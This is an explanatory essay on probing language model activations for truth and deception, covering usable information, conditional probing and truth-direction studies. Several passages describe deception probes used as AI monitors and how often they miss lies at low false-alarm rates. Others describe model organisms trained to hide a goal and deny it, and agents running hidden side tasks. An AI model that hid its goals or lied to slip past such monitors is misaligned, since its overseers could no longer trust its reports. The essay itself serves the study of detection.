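# Whether accurate probes show that a language model represents truth or deception

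## Probes, usable information and the role of the decoder

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to predict something about the text the model is processing. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers run linear classifiers on brain scans to work out what a brain is representing. The best-known probes for language models predict whether a statement is true or whether an answer is honest, often very accurately. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier, built by Bürger and colleagues in 2024, that told unambiguous true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the activity at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

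Whether a language model represents truth matters to people who hope to monitor AI systems, because if a model's lies show up in its internal activity, a detector that needs little compute could flag them. But if a simple probe sorts true statements from false ones 95% of the time, that accuracy depends on the model, the dataset and the probe together. Researchers choose beforehand the set of functions the probe can come from, and their choice affects how much information about truth a layer appears to contain.

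### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it has computed, for each token, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B). That list is the activation at that layer and position. Write it as $x$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results up together with a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

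$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method. It runs the model over statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," records one layer's activation at the final token, and subtracts the average activation. It then fits the weights, without the constant $b$, on 70% of the statements and tests the probe on the other 30%. Other methods need far less data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight existing linear probes, one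 of which comes from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" Its direction is the activation at the answer "no" minus the activation at the answer "yes". The eight probes also read different tokens. Some read the last token of the statement, and some read every token of the answer. For most of them, the best layer was near the middle of the network.

Accuracy is the share of cases a probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. When one label is much more common than the other, a probe can score well by always predicting it, so researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every negative case above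 every positive one.

Even AUROC can mislead when a probe is used as a monitor, because a monitor that checks millions of harmless outputs needs a very low false-alarm rate. A deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as reproduced in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, a probe with a higher AUROC of 0.979 caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and 56.8% at 2%. The two probes were tested on different data, so these figures don't show which is better, but they do show that a probe with an AUROC close to 1 can miss four in five cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

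### False statements, lies and deception

The labels used for a probe matter as much as its accuracy score. A false statement doesn't match the world. Von Klinski and colleagues, following the philosopher Don Fallis, define a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. Someone who sincerely thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, makes a false statement but doesn't lie. If the same person tells a tourist it is Canberra in order to mislead them, they are lying, even though the statement is true. Deception is a broader category that normally involves an intent to mislead, and a speaker can deceive using only true sentences.

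For this reason, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained their probes on "knowing falsehoods" rather than deception. A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model believes is false, and they accept the odd consequence that it can be objectively true. One of their cases uses two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some behaviour. Both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it, so its denial is a lie and the other's is honest. A text classifier can't tell the identical denials apart, but a probe on the activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

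Probes are called truth probes, lie detectors or deception probes, but these names don't reliably indicate which labels the probes were trained on. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that some of the "deception" probes are effectively trained as lie detectors. On the face of it, a probe trained on true and false sentences about cities has learned nothing about what any speaker believes.

### Why Shannon information gives no answer

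"The layer represents truth" sounds like a claim about information, and the standard measure of information is Claude Shannon's. The entropy $H(Y)$ of a label $Y$ is the average uncertainty about it in bits; a label that is true half the time and false half the time has 1 bit. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the drop in that uncertainty once an observer sees $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

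One might propose measuring the mutual information between activations and truth labels, and taking a high value to mean that the model represents truth.

But processing never increases mutual information. By the data-processing inequality, $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any function $t$. With the model's weights fixed, an activation is a function of the text, so the raw text carries at least as much information about a label, such as whether a sentence is true, as any layer does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection to probes for grammar. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one can in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the two carry exactly the same information about any label.

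Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that different inputs never produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for the kind of transformer that underlies current language models. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different activations at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations.

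This makes Shannon information useless for the question. The truth of "The city of Paris is in France" depends on the sentence alone, so on a balanced set of such statements, the full 1 bit is present in both a trained network and one with random weights. Yet in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of simple probe on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B all reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights and only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights.

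(The inequality holds for one fixed model. Pool the two organisms that issue the same denial, and the activations can carry more about the label than the text, because the weights are now a second source of variation.)

Mutual information doesn't capture this difference because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since such an observer could decrypt them, but they look like noise to an officer without the key. Decrypting them makes them useful to the officer without increasing the mutual information.

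### Usable information

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is to write the observer into the definition. Choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, the predictive family. Each member $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for each value of the label. The family has to meet one condition, "optional ignorance": whenever some member can output a given prediction, another member outputs that same prediction whatever the input. An observer must be free to disregard what it sees. Then define the best average loss that the family can reach with the input, and the best it can reach without:

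$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad H_\mathcal{V}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big]$$

The first quantity is the conditional $\mathcal{V}$-entropy. Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = \underbrace{H_\mathcal{V}(Y)}_{\text{best loss without the input}} - \underbrace{H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)}_{\text{best loss with it}}$$

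If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family of functions, it can be much lower, but never negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

Computation can create usable information. Ordinary text-processing functions can extract almost nothing about an opponent's plans from an encrypted message but plenty from the decrypted one, so decryption creates information that those functions can use. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies this idea to neural networks, where a layer can make a label easier to predict than it was from the layer's input. It also proposes counting only the usable information that a layer adds beyond a stated baseline, called conditional usable information.

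*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) illustrates the size of the effect for truth with a comparison. A simple decoder that saw only a statement's wording, as counts of short word sequences, was trained on true and false number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations. It scored 0.49, which is chance. Published probes on the activations of two Llama-2 models scored 0.97 with the same training and test sets. The comparison is imperfect because each family of predictors takes a particular kind of input, and someone has to choose how to present the text to it. Still, such a large gap is hard to attribute to that choice.

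Researchers can also estimate usable information from a finite sample, which for Shannon information in thousands of dimensions is notoriously difficult. Xu and colleagues prove that with $N$ examples, and with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the estimate is off by no more than

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the family is and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, while $B$ caps the size of the log-probabilities. This guarantee is loose. If a probe's probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, the second term alone is about 0.36 bits at 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. A cruder method is often good enough. No probe in the family can do better than the family's best member, so any single probe's average loss on enough fresh examples gives a lower bound on the usable information.

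Usable information depends on both the probe family and the distribution of the data, and both dependences cause problems later. Enlarging the family can only lower the two entropies or leave them unchanged, because a larger set has at least as good a best member, but their difference could still rise or fall. If both families contain every constant prediction, $H_\mathcal{V}(Y)$ is the entropy of the label in both cases, so the larger family never yields less usable information. A logistic probe with a constant term $b$ meets this condition because, with all the weights at zero, $b$ can produce any fixed probability. Without $b$, the probe's only constant prediction is 50%. This is harmless on balanced labels, but on a dataset where 90% of the statements are true it can inflate the result, because the starting uncertainty is calculated as 1 bit when the label's entropy is only 0.47 bits.

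### Two activations and a product

A toy case shows how much can depend on the choice of family. Suppose a model has just two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are independent and each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Let the label be their product, $y = a_1 a_2$, where $+1$ means true and $-1$ means false, so the label is true when the two activations agree.

Give the job to a linear probe with score $s = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + b$. Its loss on each case depends on the margin $m = ys$, which is positive when the probe leans the right way, and equals $\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$. There are four equally likely cases:

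| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $y$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $\;\;\,w_1 + w_2 + b$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-w_1 - w_2 + b$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-w_1 + w_2 - b$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $\;\;\,w_1 - w_2 - b$ |

The four margins add up to zero for any weights. Since the loss curve is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin, which is $\log_2(1 + e^0) = 1$ bit. A linear probe does best by setting all its parameters to zero and answering 50% each time, so its usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

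If the decoder can multiply $a_1$ and $a_2$, it can use the score $s = c\,a_1 a_2$. Every margin then equals $c$, so the loss falls towards zero as $c$ grows, and the usable information is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit, the maximum. The activations are the same in both calculations.

A probe class with 0 bits of usable information can still reach 75% accuracy, because the linear rule "true only if $a_1 + a_2 > 1$" gets three of the four cases right. The class gets 0 bits because a logistic probe ties its confidence to distance from the boundary, and the one case the rule gets wrong is three times as far from it as the others. A family that could apply the same rule with a flat 75% confidence would extract 0.19 bits. The choice of family therefore covers how scores turn into probabilities as well as the shape of the boundary.

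The toy case also shows that a linear probe's success depends on the data. If we keep only the examples with $a_2 = +1$, the label is just $a_1$, and the linear probe gets the full bit. That same probe is wrong on every example with $a_2 = -1$.

Something close to this happens in real models. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained language models on a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, and the model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. In the notation above, the true bit is the product of the answer the game prescribes and the role of the listener, so a linear probe could not recover it from those two alone. At the final layer of a Gemma-2-9B model, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, which is almost perfectly backwards. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation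 scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the layer must also hold the true bit in some other linear form. Jayabahu suspects this is a retained copy of the prompt, which would be a less significant finding than a belief.

### What 95% accuracy is worth in bits

Take balanced labels, so that the starting uncertainty is 1 bit, and a probe that is right 95% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 95%. Its average loss is

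$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29$$

and the information it extracts is about 0.71 bits. The same sum gives 0.53 bits for 90% accuracy and 0.92 for 99%. As with any single probe, these are floors for the family it came from.

But accuracy alone doesn't determine how many bits a probe extracts. A probe with the same 95% accuracy that assigns 99.9% confidence to its answer on every statement extracts only 0.50 bits, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A probe that is correct with full confidence on 90% of statements and assigns 50% confidence on the rest is also 95% accurate on average, but it extracts 0.90 bits. For probes whose confidence matches how often they are right, 95% accuracy can correspond to anywhere from 0.71 to 0.90 bits.

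### Decoder-class relativity

The amount of information a state carries about a label, in the sense that matters for probes, is defined only relative to a class of decoders. This decoder-class relativity also appears in realistic settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained several probes on the same data to detect hidden side tasks in the work of an AI agent, Kimi K3. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, small neural networks given the same activations reached 0.94, and two larger designs reached 0.98, although the larger designs also received more tokens as input. On most of the other large models, the designs were within 0.05 of each other, so the effect of decoder class ranges from large to almost none depending on the model.

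People who accept all this can still disagree about what a probe with 95% accuracy shows. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways scientists use the term "representation". Some require only that a state carry information, others that the information be in a usable format, and others that the system actually use it. They add that a format is usable only relative to some decoder, much as an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone who has the key.

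Views about truth probes divide along similar lines. One is that a network knows whatever it makes easier to predict, so the evidence is the usable information that its layers add. Another is that models have a general truth direction, which a linear probe can find on one topic and apply to others. The central text for this position is *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who concede that their simple statements cannot separate truth from properties such as "commonly believed". A more demanding view, rooted in philosophy, requires that the model use the state the probe detects and that this state can be wrong, but a probe's accuracy tests neither condition. Researchers also disagree about whether any one class of decoders is right, or whether to let the class vary and penalize each probe for the bits it takes to learn, as description-length measures do.

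## The view that a network knows what it makes easier to predict

In the blog post *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, the computer scientist John Hewitt gives the most permissive account of what an accurate probe shows: "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". On this view, a network knows something about truth if a linear probe can extract truth more easily from one of its layers than from the text. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the network believes anything or uses what the probe found.

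### Two descriptions of a prime number

Hewitt's first example comes from Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The largest known prime at the time was $2^{43112609} - 1$, which would take about 30,000 pages to print. Anyone could apparently beat the record by naming "the first prime larger than $2^{43112609} - 1$". The description picks out exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it. Yet most people would say nobody knows this prime.

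Aaronson attributes the difference to how much computation is still needed to get the digits. Given $k$, a fast algorithm writes out the digits of $2^k - 1$ in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. We know of no comparably fast algorithm for finding the next prime, so we have to search for it. Hewitt checks this explanation by replacing primes with even numbers. "The next even number after this one" does seem known, because finding it takes no searching. How much knowledge a description contains therefore depends on how much work we must do to extract it.

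Everyday talk about knowledge often follows the same pattern. Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker: many people can quickly confirm that $43 \times 37 = 1591$ but can't say what the prime factors of 1591 are, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowing is often a matter of having a quick method for a whole family of questions. But one question can belong to several families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is a question about whether a large number is composite, which most people find hard to answer, but also about a number ending in 0, which makes it easy. A correct answer doesn't show which method the person used. Similarly, a probe that sorts statements about cities may have a method for identifying true statements in general or only one that works on statements about cities.

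### Three boxes

Hewitt's second example uses a problem called 3SAT. Given a logical formula with $n$ variables, the task is to find true-or-false values that make the whole formula true. There are $2^n$ combinations of values. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every formula. Hewitt imagines three boxes that take these formulas as input.

Whenever a 3SAT formula has a solution, the gold box prints one as a string of zeros and ones. Hewitt expects readers to agree that this box has knowledge of 3SAT.

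The "unk" box prints $n$ words, each either "blep" or "fren". Its makers flipped a coin to decide which word means 1 and kept the result secret. Across many such boxes, the words would not correlate with the solutions. But a scientist can work out the code for any single box and then read off solutions almost as easily as from the gold box. The unk box is meant to show that a system can hold knowledge in a form nobody chose, even if people need a decoder to read it. Hewitt compares the probe to this decoder.

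The "id" box prints a unique serial number for each formula. The number identifies the formula, so it carries the same information in Shannon's sense. But finding a solution from the number is no easier than finding one from the formula, so Hewitt concludes that the id box knows nothing about 3SAT.

Hewitt argues that neural networks are often like the unk box, in that they have done most of the computation needed to find some property and stored the result in their own code. The comparison slightly understates how much a probe may contribute to that computation. The unk box's secret is a single bit, which anyone can find by trying both codes on a formula and checking which one solves it, whereas a linear probe on Llama-3-8B has to fit 4,096 weights to labelled examples.

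### Subtracting a baseline

"Easier to predict" is a comparison, so it needs something to compare with. In baselined probing, researchers train one probe on the representation $R$ and another on a baseline $B$, such as the input text, and subtract the scores. If the score is the negative of the average log loss, the result estimates

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to Y) - I_\mathcal{V}(B \to Y)$$

Subtraction can mislead when $R$ and $B$ hold different parts of the information. Hewitt illustrates this with a sentence in which "record" appears as both a noun and a verb. A probe that sees each word without its context tags both occurrences the same way and gets 75% of the words right. Suppose a representation encodes the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, and is all zeros for the rest. A probe on it gets 25%. Baselined probing scores this representation at −50 points, although it supplies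 exactly the information the baseline lacked.

*Conditional probing*, which Hewitt wrote with Kawin Ethayarajh, Percy Liang and Christopher Manning, fixes this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives $B$ and $R$ joined end to end, and the other receives $B$ with zeros in place of $R$. The difference in their losses estimates conditional usable information:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid B) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid R, B)$$

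In the "record" example, the combined probe gets every word right, so the representation scores 25 points. Conditional usable information is never negative, because a probe can always set its weights on $R$ to zero. It is also never smaller than the baselined figure, because the difference between them is $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid R) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid R, B)$, which is what the baseline adds to the representation and can't be negative either.

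A linear probe on the joined inputs can still combine them only linearly. In the earlier toy case of two activations and their product, let $B$ be one activation and $R$ the other. Giving the probe $R$ as well as $B$ would not improve its predictions, although the two together determine the label.

### What conditioning changed in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods on two older language models, using linear probes. ELMo has an input layer, which gives each word the same vector in every context, followed by two layers that take context into account. Earlier work had found more grammatical information in layer 1 than in layer 2. One suspicion was that layer 1 merely kept a clearer record of which word it was processing. With the input layer as the baseline, the results in bits were:

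| Property | Layer 1, baselined | Layer 2, baselined | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning cuts the gap between the layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so the suspicion was about half right. In theory the conditional figure can't be lower than the baselined one, but in the table it is 0.01 bits lower for sentiment in layer 1. This gives a rough idea of the measurement error, so differences of that size mean little here.

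RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its input layer, shows a larger change. A probe that predicts part of speech from the input layer alone has a loss of 0.336 bits. The loss is 0.117 bits at layer 4 and 0.161 at layer 12, so by baselined probing the gain shrinks from 0.22 bits to 0.18. When the probes are also given the input layer, the losses are 0.109 and 0.116, and the gain barely changes, from 0.23 bits to 0.22. The later layers mostly lose information that is available from the word alone.

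Sentiment is different. The loss is no lower at layer 1 (0.645 bits) than at the input layer (0.643), and it reaches its minimum of 0.462 only at layer 7. Conditioning doesn't change this pattern. If truth, like sentiment, is a property of whole sentences that takes several layers to compute, then word vectors are too weak a baseline to tell us much.

### The same sum for truth

A stronger baseline for truth is text likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the words of a statement. True statements often have a higher likelihood than false ones, and anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can compute the likelihood without a probe. As an invented example, suppose half the statements are true, so the label has 1 bit of entropy.

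| What the probe sees | Loss that remains | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Text likelihood | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Activations | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The probe on activations gains 0.55 bits, but the conditional usable information is only

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to Y \mid B) = 0.50 - 0.40 = 0.10 \text{ bits}$$

Baselined probing would give 0.05. Probes that are equally confident about every statement would be about 89% accurate using likelihood alone, 91% using activations alone, and 92% using both. A paper that reported only the 91% would be accurate but would mislead most readers about how much the activations added.

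The network could know more than 0.1 bits' worth about truth, because it computed the likelihood too. If the baseline is the raw text, and a linear probe on word counts gets nothing from it, then by Hewitt's standard the network gets credit for all 0.6 bits. The 0.1 bits measured against likelihood are a narrower figure, the amount an observer gains by looking inside the model when its output probabilities are already available. Claims that a model "knows more than it says" depend on this narrower figure.

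### How much the inside adds in practice

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, define knowledge much as Hewitt does, by how well a linear observer can predict the label from a layer. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The model answered YES every time, although only half of the conclusions were valid. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on forms of argument it hadn't seen in training.

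Much of this apparent hidden knowledge was already present in the model's output scores. Before a model answers, it gives each possible word a score, and the difference between its scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. These differences were in roughly the right order but all too high, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model always answered YES. Changing only the cut-off for YES raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than that of the score difference, and this gap shrank to 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

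The probe's advantage was larger on a task about following directions on a grid, where the wording of an answer gave no clue to whether it was right. On short routes, the small model's score difference reached 0.587 and the probe reached 0.704. But when the models had to write out their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length, matched or beat the probes, and adding the activations to those features didn't help.

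*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap for factual recall. The study put about 1,700 questions with obscure answers, such as who makes a certain vehicle, to three models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranked the correct one higher. A linear probe beat the best score based on output probabilities by 40% on average, but the gain was only 14% for Llama-3-8B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So activations can make correct answers much easier to identify than the output alone does, but the gain varies so much between tasks and models that researchers have to measure it each time.

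### If the network never uses the knowledge

One objection to Hewitt is that a probe may find something the network never uses. Hewitt accepts this but replies that people adapt large networks to many tasks and build their internal representations into other systems, often ignoring the original predictions. These people benefit from knowing what they can easily extract from a layer, whether or not the original network uses it.

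Models often encode information they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with that task, because it never varied. Yet probes recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these models with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When a similar model, trained on the full mixed data, started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, where chance is 50%. In another experiment, with artificial data, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it varied randomly with respect to the models' task.

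These models were small and predate today's, but the logical point doesn't depend on size. The probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could matter to the model's task. Hewitt's reply still works for someone who wants to build on the network, for example by adding a monitor that flags false statements, because the monitor can use information that the model doesn't use. But the reply doesn't help explain why the model said what it said.

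### If someone invents a better decoder

Another objection is that, under this definition, a network seems to know more whenever someone invents a better probe, even though none of its weights have changed. Hewitt offers two answers. We can accept this odd result, because the definition always depended on who was doing the extracting. Or we can say that the better probe existed as a mathematical function before anyone found it, so any probe gives only a lower bound on what the network knows.

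The same oddity arises with prime numbers. Suppose a prime counts as known when we have an algorithm guaranteed to find it quickly. Aaronson points out that a proof of Cramér's conjecture, which limits the gaps between primes, would then make "the next prime after $2^k - 1$" a known prime. The proof would guarantee that the search is short without changing the number.

The lower-bound answer is right about plain usable information, which normally can't fall when the family of probes grows. But Hewitt's thesis is about what the network makes *easier* to predict, and a better probe can also extract more from the baseline. In the invented example, a more flexible family might lower the loss from likelihood alone from 0.50 to 0.38 bits and the loss from both inputs from 0.40 to 0.35. Both probes would improve, but the conditional usable information would drop from 0.10 bits to 0.03. A poorly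 trained baseline probe also makes the activations appear to add more than they do. One good probe on the activations is enough to prove that the information is there, but showing that the activations add something also requires knowing that no better use of the baseline exists. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge has the same asymmetry. It requires only one internal score, but that score has to beat every possible external score, of which they tested three.

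Saying that the better decoder existed all along raises a worse difficulty, because a decoder that turns the id box's serial number back into a formula and then solves it also exists. If undiscovered decoders of any power count, the id box knows as much as the gold box. Philosophers such as John Searle have similarly argued that a waterfall could count as computing anything, including chess moves, if its states were labelled suitably. Aaronson responds that whoever worked out the labels would have to solve the chess problem, and the waterfall would contribute nothing. Complexity theorists avoid such empty equivalences by allowing only translations too weak to solve the problem on their own.

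Hewitt's view needs the same restriction, which makes the lower bound apply only to a stated family of decoders. *Conditional probing* treats the family as a hypothesis about how the network stores information and deliberately doesn't name a correct one. For truth, linear probes look weak enough, since a linear function of a sentence's word counts has no obvious way to determine whether an unfamiliar claim is true. A decoder as powerful as a language model could answer from the text alone, so its success would not be evidence about the network under study.

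### Books, models and lies

Hewitt grants that a book also "knows" things in this sense. An encyclopedia makes the capital of Australia easier to predict, and using the word "knows" there is uncontroversial. But a misprint in an encyclopedia isn't a lie, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The question is therefore whether information that is easy to extract from a model can be treated as something the model believes.

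The small model that always answered YES suggests that this view of knowledge can't establish that a model is lying. The model gave 600 wrong answers, and the probe, which was right about 90% of the time overall, had the correct verdict on most of them. If knowing something means making it easier to predict, the model said hundreds of things that it knew to be false. Yet Villuri and colleagues found that it also answered YES almost every time when they negated the question, and that the version not trained to follow instructions already leaned heavily towards YES. A fixed bias in the cut-off between YES and NO explains the answers, and it would be strange to call them lies. A model also isn't lying when it fails 1,000 times to produce an answer that a probe on its activations would rank first. Gekhman and colleagues compare that failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

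A defender of Hewitt's view could train the probe on lies rather than on false statements, and measure how much easier the activations make it to predict the label "lie". Goyal, Cen and Ho did something close to this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), using four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Their detector first saw only the reply, then also the word probabilities, then one hidden layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. At each step they froze what the detector had already learned and trained a new part alongside it, which resembles conditional probing. Adding the first hidden layer made a crucial difference, but adding further layers helped little. On kinds of lie that were missing from the training data, more access sometimes failed to help. This is consistent with the rule that extra inputs never hurt the best probe, because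 that rule applies only to the data used to choose the probe.

Finding usable information about the label "lie" is a good reason to think that a detector will work on similar cases. But deciding which training replies were lies required evidence of what the model believed. The probe can't provide that evidence, because it was trained on the assumption that the labels were correct.

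## The view that models have a general truth direction

To find out what a model believes, researchers can start with statements so simple that the model almost certainly knows which are true, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Researchers who think that models have a general truth direction train a probe on statements like these. They then test whether the same direction separates true from false statements of other kinds, and whether shifting activations along it changes what the model calls true. Their argument has five steps:

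1. The probe is simple, usually linear, so it could not have worked out the answers by itself.
2. It is accurate on new statements like those in its training data, so the layer holds usable information about truth.
3. It transfers to statements with other topics and other grammar, so it has not just picked up a quirk of the training data.
4. Moving activations along its direction changes the model's answers, so later layers use what the probe reads.
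5. The best explanation is that the model represents truth along that direction.

The conclusion that models have a general truth direction is only as strong as the case against other explanations for the probes' accuracy. Several of the main studies were designed to strengthen that case after someone showed that an earlier probe failed.

### Early classifiers and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained classifiers on activations to separate true statements from false ones, such as claims about where companies have their headquarters. Despite the title, the labels recorded whether a statement was true, not whether anyone was lying. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* notes that the classifiers were non-linear, which makes it harder to argue than with a linear probe that the classifier is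 too simple to work out the truth itself.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not". A classifier that had learned to recognize truth should have classified "Paris is not in Japan" correctly. Few claims now depend on the classifiers, but researchers still use the data. *The Geometry of Truth* took its company statements from this dataset, and researchers trained the best-known deception probe on the same collection of facts.

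### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without truth labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that a clear-cut question can't have both "Yes" and "No" as its answer. It writes out each question once with each answer and records an activation for both versions. The two groups of activations obviously differ in their last word, so the method subtracts each group's average. A linear probe then gives the "Yes" version a probability $p^+$ of being true and the "No" version a probability $p^-$, and training lowers

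$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term stops the probe from answering 50% every time, which would be consistent but gives a loss of 0.25 per question. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of only $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$.

Across five models and ten datasets, this unsupervised probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers, with the cut-off adjusted so that half were "Yes", were right 67.2% of the time, and a logistic probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The unsupervised probe's score is slightly inflated because its training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues used whichever choice scored better on the test set.

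They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's adjusted answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is what one would expect if the model represented the correct answer internally but imitated the mistakes in its prompt.

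Properties other than truth can also take opposite values in the two versions of a question. For example, a probe could label "Yes" true for every question that mentions an animal and "No" true for all the others, and its loss would be exactly zero. The same holds for any other property of the question. A linear probe can learn such a solution only if the layer encodes it in a suitable form, but a probe that tracked truth would not have a lower loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. Later studies have mostly used the method as a comparison for probes trained with labels.

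### Simple statements on many topics

Marks and Tegmark went back to labels but made the statements as plain as they could. *The Geometry of Truth* uses the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and the following data:

| Statements | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." | 1,496, plus 1,496 negations |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." | 354, plus 354 negations |
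| Number comparisons | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." | 1,980 with "larger", 1,980 with "smaller" |
| Two cities | Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" | 1,500 of each |
| Companies | "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg." | 1,200 |
| Assorted claims | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." | 4,450 |
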